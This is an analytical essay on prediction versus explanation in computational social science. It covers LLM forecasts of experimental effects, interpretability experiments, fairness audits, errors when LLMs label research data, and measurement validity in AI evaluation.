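Predicting an average effect can be much easier than predicting one person's life, and language models have become good at it. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to answer as samples of Americans would in 70 survey experiments, and compared the simulated answers between conditions. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which matched or exceeded the accuracy of human forecasters. The later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't have just memorized their results. However, the correlation doesn't show whether the predicted effects were the right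 size, because doubling every forecast would leave it at 0.85.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans of economics studies, nearly all randomized experiments, and had the models predict how large each effect would be. For 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its average squared error was 39 percent lower than it would have been if it had always predicted the mean effect in the other papers. Some of the remaining error is chance variation in the experiments' results. Where Vivalt could subtract this, the reduction was 55 percent. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly good, with wider ranges for the effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

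These results weaken the reply that black-box models fail when someone intervenes. Vivalt's questions were about interventions, often in new settings, so answering them is close to what Hofman, Watts and colleagues mean by integrative modeling. The model that answered them is far more opaque than the image classifier in Wallach's article. Still, its training text presumably includes reports of many earlier experiments, so social scientists' explanatory work probably supplied much of the information behind its answers. Vivalt also found that forecasts tended to be more accurate when study plans were longer.

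Success at one kind of prediction doesn't guarantee success at another. Suppose 60 percent of real people support a policy without a message and 64 percent with it, while a simulation gives 61 percent in both cases. The simulation is off by only 1 and 3 points, but it misses the effect entirely. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this pattern in a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three language models were almost as accurate about individual answers as regressions trained on human data, but their errors about the effects of messages were twice as large. Giving the models examples of similar people's answers brought the simulated answers closer to the real ones, but usually made the estimated effects less accurate. All three were small models that are now well out of date, so we can't infer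 much from them about the size of current models' errors, but effects need to be tested separately whichever model is used.

Li and Ji found that belief in climate change and taking action had a correlation of only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 in answers simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The simulated people acted on their beliefs more consistently than real people do, so a researcher who studied them to learn why people act would probably overrate the importance of belief.

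Simulations of particular groups and people have also had problems. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, Smith (2026) found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which "digital twins" did not reproduce the views of the individuals they were modeled on. Further training can help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers from 210 past experiments. Its predictions for studies outside its training data then matched the spread of human answers 26 percent better than before. Madden (2025) replies in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* that such a model may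 be learning only the patterns in its training data and nothing more general about human motives. Madden would use language models as pattern matchers within stated limits.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it, and identifying what produced it. A language model can do the first two without the third. If someone turns down a gamble, the cause may be a dislike of losses, a general aversion to risk, or attention to the wrong number, and a model can predict the refusal without distinguishing between them. The reason it gives doesn't settle which cause was at work, because a model could predict the choice and then make up a plausible story. Wang wants researchers to name a specific cause and look for evidence that would distinguish it from the alternatives. To test for a dislike of losses,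 they could present the same gamble with its outcomes framed as gains and see whether choices change.

Wang is right that accurate prediction doesn't identify a cause, but ordinary social science also has trouble identifying causes. A regression coefficient with the expected sign can fit several causes, even when it comes with a persuasive explanation. The North Carolina experiment used random assignment and still could not separate the effect of competitive pressure from that of reassurance about the law.

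### A test between the positions

Researchers can test whether explanations improve predictions when circumstances change, but no experiment can settle whether understanding is worth having for its own sake. A political scientist, for example, may want to know why senators break with their party without planning to forecast or change anything.

The larger records experiment proposed earlier, with its four versions of the letter, would be a good place to start. Before any letters went out, social scientists would write down a theory of why officials comply and use it to forecast the effect of each version in each state. A second group would forecast the effects using a language model with no access to the theory, and a third would give the same model the theory. One experiment would produce too few effects to judge the forecasts by, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison in dozens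 of settings, including some where the theory and past results imply opposite effects.

If the theorists did best, and by a wider margin in unfamiliar settings, Wallach's side would have a practical reason to put explanation first. If the language model did best without the theory, even where past results were misleading, people who only need to know what will happen could do without an explanation. If the language model did best with the theory, that would be good evidence for Hofman, Sharma and Watts's view that prediction and explanation complement each other.

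## Whether her proposed safeguards work

Wallach wants interpretable models, detailed error analysis and help from social scientists even when a researcher only wants to predict. She has helped test interpretability.

### Interpretable models and apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, including Wallach and Hofman, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

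Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with the help of a model. They saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its size, its number of bathrooms and its distance from the subway. About half had a model that used only two of these facts, and the rest had one that used all eight. Within each half, some people saw the model's arithmetic and others saw only its answer. The simpler model was:

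price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The two models' predicted prices were the same after rounding for all but one of the apartments, so only the presentation differed between groups. In the first experiment, participants practiced on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

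The researchers expected the clear two-feature model to be the easiest to predict, and it was. People's guesses about its output were closer than guesses about the other versions by about 0.9 standard deviations. The researchers also expected people to follow this model more closely than the opaque eight-feature one, which would have improved their estimates because the model was more accurate on average than they were. But the two groups differed by only 0.06 standard deviations, well within chance. Both effect sizes are calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes.

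The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, so the two-feature model, which adds $350,000 per bathroom, overpriced them. It priced a real apartment that had sold for $649,000 at $1.19 million, and an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $1,516,000. For the invented apartment, people who could see the model's arithmetic stayed about $37,000, or 0.19 standard deviations, closer to its inflated price than people who could not. In a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, the gap was 0.34 standard deviations. For the real apartment, people who saw the arithmetic did not stay significantly closer to the model's price in either experiment, though their estimates were less accurate.

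These effects are small. Seeing the arithmetic accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in how people handled the invented apartment in the first experiment and 3 percent in the second. But the effects are the opposite of what we would expect if transparency exposed mistakes.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they learned about the model, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and revises to $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way. People moved about as far with the clear two-feature model as with the opaque eight-feature one. This time, seeing the arithmetic made almost no difference to how well they corrected the price of the invented apartment.

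Perhaps someone who has already priced an apartment has looked at it closely, while someone shown a formula may overlook the odd number of bathrooms. The fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people by warning some of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the arithmetic again made people worse at correcting the model, by 0.37 and 0.35 standard deviations on two invented apartments. With the warning, the gap was zero for one apartment and 0.16 for the other. A gap of 0.16 is compatible with both no harm and as much harm as before, so the warning clearly worked for only one of them.

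The experiments are a good reason not to show a model's workings to every user by default, but they are much weaker evidence against interpretability for people whose job is to find faults. The participants were laypeople pricing one apartment at a time. The researchers, who were studying the formula itself, could easily see that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and they used this to choose apartments it would get wrong. Wallach's demand is well supported if it means that researchers and auditors should be able to inspect a model, but there is little evidence that transparency will protect whoever uses it.

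Later work on whether written explanations help ordinary users is also discouraging. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that a language model's explanations appeared to make people rely more on an AI system's predictions but did not meaningfully improve their average accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI with persuasive explanations than with neutral ones or none.

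### Who the errors affect

In her 2018 article, Wallach compares two models that are both 95 percent accurate. One makes its errors at random, so everyone runs the same small risk. The other is perfect for white men and right only half the time about women and minorities. For its average to come to 95 percent, white men must make up 90 percent of the cases:

0.90 × 1.00 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95

Among 10,000 people, this model makes 500 mistakes, all within the same group of 1,000. White men make up about three in ten Americans, so on data that matched the population, the model would be right about 65 percent of the time.

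A developer who knows everyone's race and sex could find this problem in minutes. Smaller gaps in accuracy take more data to detect. Detecting a difference between 95 and 90 percent accuracy four times out of five requires about 430 people in each group.

Often the developer doesn't have this information. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which Wallach co-authored, reports interviews with 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies, followed by a survey of 267 practitioners. Many interviewees said their teams could get demographic data only for whole regions or organizations, if at all. In the United States, privacy law and school policies typically prevent companies from collecting it for individual pupils. A school's overall figures can mislead if, for example, only its gifted pupils use the product. One team built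 a tool to infer people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided against using it. In the survey, 70 percent of those asked said that tools for checking fairness without individual data would be very or extremely useful.

Choosing which groups to compare takes knowledge of both the product and society. For software that grades writing, one interviewee suggested comparing native speakers with non-native speakers, a distinction that a developer thinking only of race and sex would miss. Fixing an error can also take local knowledge. An image captioning system kept misidentifying major celebrities from some countries, and the team struggled to add the right pictures because no one on the team knew what those celebrities looked like.

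Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and sought out teams that the press had criticized, so their participants probably cared more about fairness than most people in the industry. If even these participants ran into such obstacles, others probably do too, although the survey doesn't establish how many teams lack the data. Two of Wallach's concerns also conflict, because privacy rules often keep companies from collecting the records that an error analysis needs.

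### When a language model labels the data

Researchers now often use language models to label the texts they study, and the same problem can distort their findings. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 essays by pupils who had a new kind of lesson with 1,000 by pupils who did not. A sound argument appears in 400 essays in the first group and 300 in the second. A language model misses a quarter of the sound arguments in the first group and 1 percent of those in the second, and makes no other mistakes, so it counts 300 and 297. It labels about 95 percent of the essays correctly, but the measured difference between the groups shrinks from 100 essays to 3, and the lessons appear to have almost no effect.

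Those error rates come from a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026), in which the true effect was 1.0. A labeler with this pattern of errors was 93.6 percent accurate but produced an estimate of 0.37. Another, with the opposite pattern, was 93.8 percent accurate and produced 1.43. A third labeler was only 85 percent accurate but erred at random, and its estimate of 0.62 was closer to the true effect than either of the others.

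Yang and Wang then had eight language models grade essays from a randomized trial of a literacy program with 5,494 young pupils. The original human grades gave an effect size of 0.44, and the models' grades gave 0.19 to 0.35. The model that agreed best with the human grades did not come closest to the human estimate of the effect. Yang and Wang also repeated a study of Russian state television, which had found that officials were more likely to get credit for good economic news. Some models reproduced this finding, but results from others suggested that officials were more likely to get blame for bad news.

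Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, estimated how often such errors change a conclusion. They had 18 language models do 37 labeling tasks from 21 published studies, using several versions of the instructions, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each, they compared the result from human labels with that from a model's labels.

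GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26.3 percent of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 31.7 percent of the time and reversed it 4.3 percent of the time. If both kinds of case are weighted equally, the rate of wrong conclusions is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2, or about 31 percent. For the smallest models it was about 50 percent, hardly better than the 53 percent that random labels would give. The rate varied by task, from 5 percent for detecting humor to over 65 percent for some models on political ideology. On one task, some models scored 93 percent on a standard measure of labeling quality, but their labels still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

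Some of these wrong conclusions are trivial, because the researchers counted a result as wrong whenever it crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even if the estimate had barely moved. Such flips were most common close to the threshold. The models are also well out of date, and current ones would probably do better. Still, Baumann and colleagues found substantial error rates far from the threshold too. Their findings and Yang and Wang's results strongly support Wallach's view that average accuracy is not enough, because the damage depends on where the errors occur.

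Human labels can reduce false positives. When Baumann and colleagues dropped the language model and used only 100 human labels, false positives fell to around 10 percent, but a sample that small misses many real effects. Statistical corrections that combine human and machine labels also reduced false positives, but the share of real effects they missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that combines at least three imperfect labels for each text, without needing any error-free ones.

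### What social scientists add

Baumann and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, but someone has to decide what those labels mean. In *Theory In, Theory Out*, Radford and Joseph (2020) argue that every stage of a machine learning project raises questions that technical methods can't answer without social theory. They use "social theory" to mean scientifically defined concepts such as race, class and family, along with their causes and consequences.

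One of their examples concerns the choice of data. Many researchers had removed non-English tweets from their collections with a program that often failed to recognize African American English as English, so their studies underrepresented Black Americans. Radford and Joseph think these researchers could have foreseen the problem with sociolinguists' knowledge of dialects. Another concerns labeling. Joseph and colleagues asked people without special training to mark social identities in tweets, and the labels were unreliable even after the labelers had discussed the task. The labels improved significantly when the team adopted a precise definition from a sociological theory and had specialists in that theory do the labeling.

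Neither example shows how much theory contributed. Anyone who compared the program's error rates across dialects would have found the problem with the tweets, although it may take a sociolinguist to think of comparing them. In the identity project, the definition and the labelers changed at the same time, so the new labelers' expertise alone might explain the improvement. The Fragile Families Challenge is better evidence, because a model using four variables chosen by an expert predicted nearly as well as the best models.

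Wallach's claim that social scientists already know the ethical problems is harder to defend. Leslie (2022), in *Don't "research fast and break things"*, looked for ethics in prominent works on computational social science and found very little. None of the 66 chapters in a four-volume collection from 2010 is about ethics. A widely cited manifesto from 2012 doesn't discuss research ethics, and a textbook from 2014 mentions ethics twice in passing. Counting mentions is a crude test, and Leslie acknowledges that professional associations had published guidelines on internet research since 2002. But the editor of the 2010 collection, Nigel Gilbert, is a sociologist, so computer scientists aren't solely responsible for the neglect.

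Leslie sorts the field's ethical problems into five kinds: how researchers treat their subjects, how the work affects communities, how good the research is, how far it depends on the companies and agencies that control the data, and whether it adds to existing inequalities. The best-known case is about consent. For a study published in 2014, a team from Facebook, Cornell and the University of California, which included social scientists, manipulated the emotional content that almost 700,000 Facebook users saw, without telling them, to find out whether moods spread.

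Older safeguards also work less well online. A researcher who meets people in person can answer their questions before they agree to take part, but it is hard to know whether people have understood an online form. Removing names from a dataset may not protect the people in it, because others can identify them by linking it to other datasets. Leslie blames much of the neglect on a culture that ranks the exact sciences above fields such as history, anthropology and ethics, and wants researchers to involve the people their work affects. This supports Wallach's call for collaboration, but it also means that social scientists can't yet solve all of these problems.

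### Measurement and validity

Wallach later made her demand more specific. As Radford and Joseph report, she and Abigail Jacobs argued that machine learning researchers neglect measurement, the step from an abstract concept to recorded values. Measurements are valid to the extent that they reflect the concept. Rearrest records, for example, are a flawed measure of crime because they reflect whom the police choose to arrest as well as who commits crimes. A model could predict rearrest perfectly and still be a poor guide to crime, and checking it against more arrest records would not reveal this.

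In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to tests of generative AI. They adapt a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, which separates deciding exactly what a concept means from deciding how to record it. Suppose a company wants to measure how much text its chatbot produces that demeans social groups. It first chooses the groups, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then uses research in linguistics and social psychology to list the patterns that count as demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. Once the list is complete, it decides who will count these patterns in the chatbot's output, what instructions to give them and how to combine the counts.

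People who know nothing about software can join the argument over the definition. Someone with a disability might point out that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence about validity, several of which go beyond asking whether the definition looks right. The company could compare its scores with those from another method, or check that its scores don't simply measure hostile language. It should also consider the consequences of using the scores. A filter based on them might block the chatbot's answer to a disabled user who wants help writing about their own life.

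Wallach and colleagues also answer developers who say they have no time, money or desire to talk to social scientists. These developers can still use the framework, they write, although talking to social scientists is "probably a good idea" when a concept is bound up with people and society, especially if the stakes are high. This is a considerable retreat from 2018, when working with social scientists was Wallach's most important demand. It is also more practical, since many teams will never hire a sociologist. But the paper doesn't compare tests designed with and without the framework, or with and without social scientists, and how well the framework works will depend a lot on who applies it. A developer who doesn't know that "inspirational" can be demeaning may check the list carefully and still not notice that this is missing.
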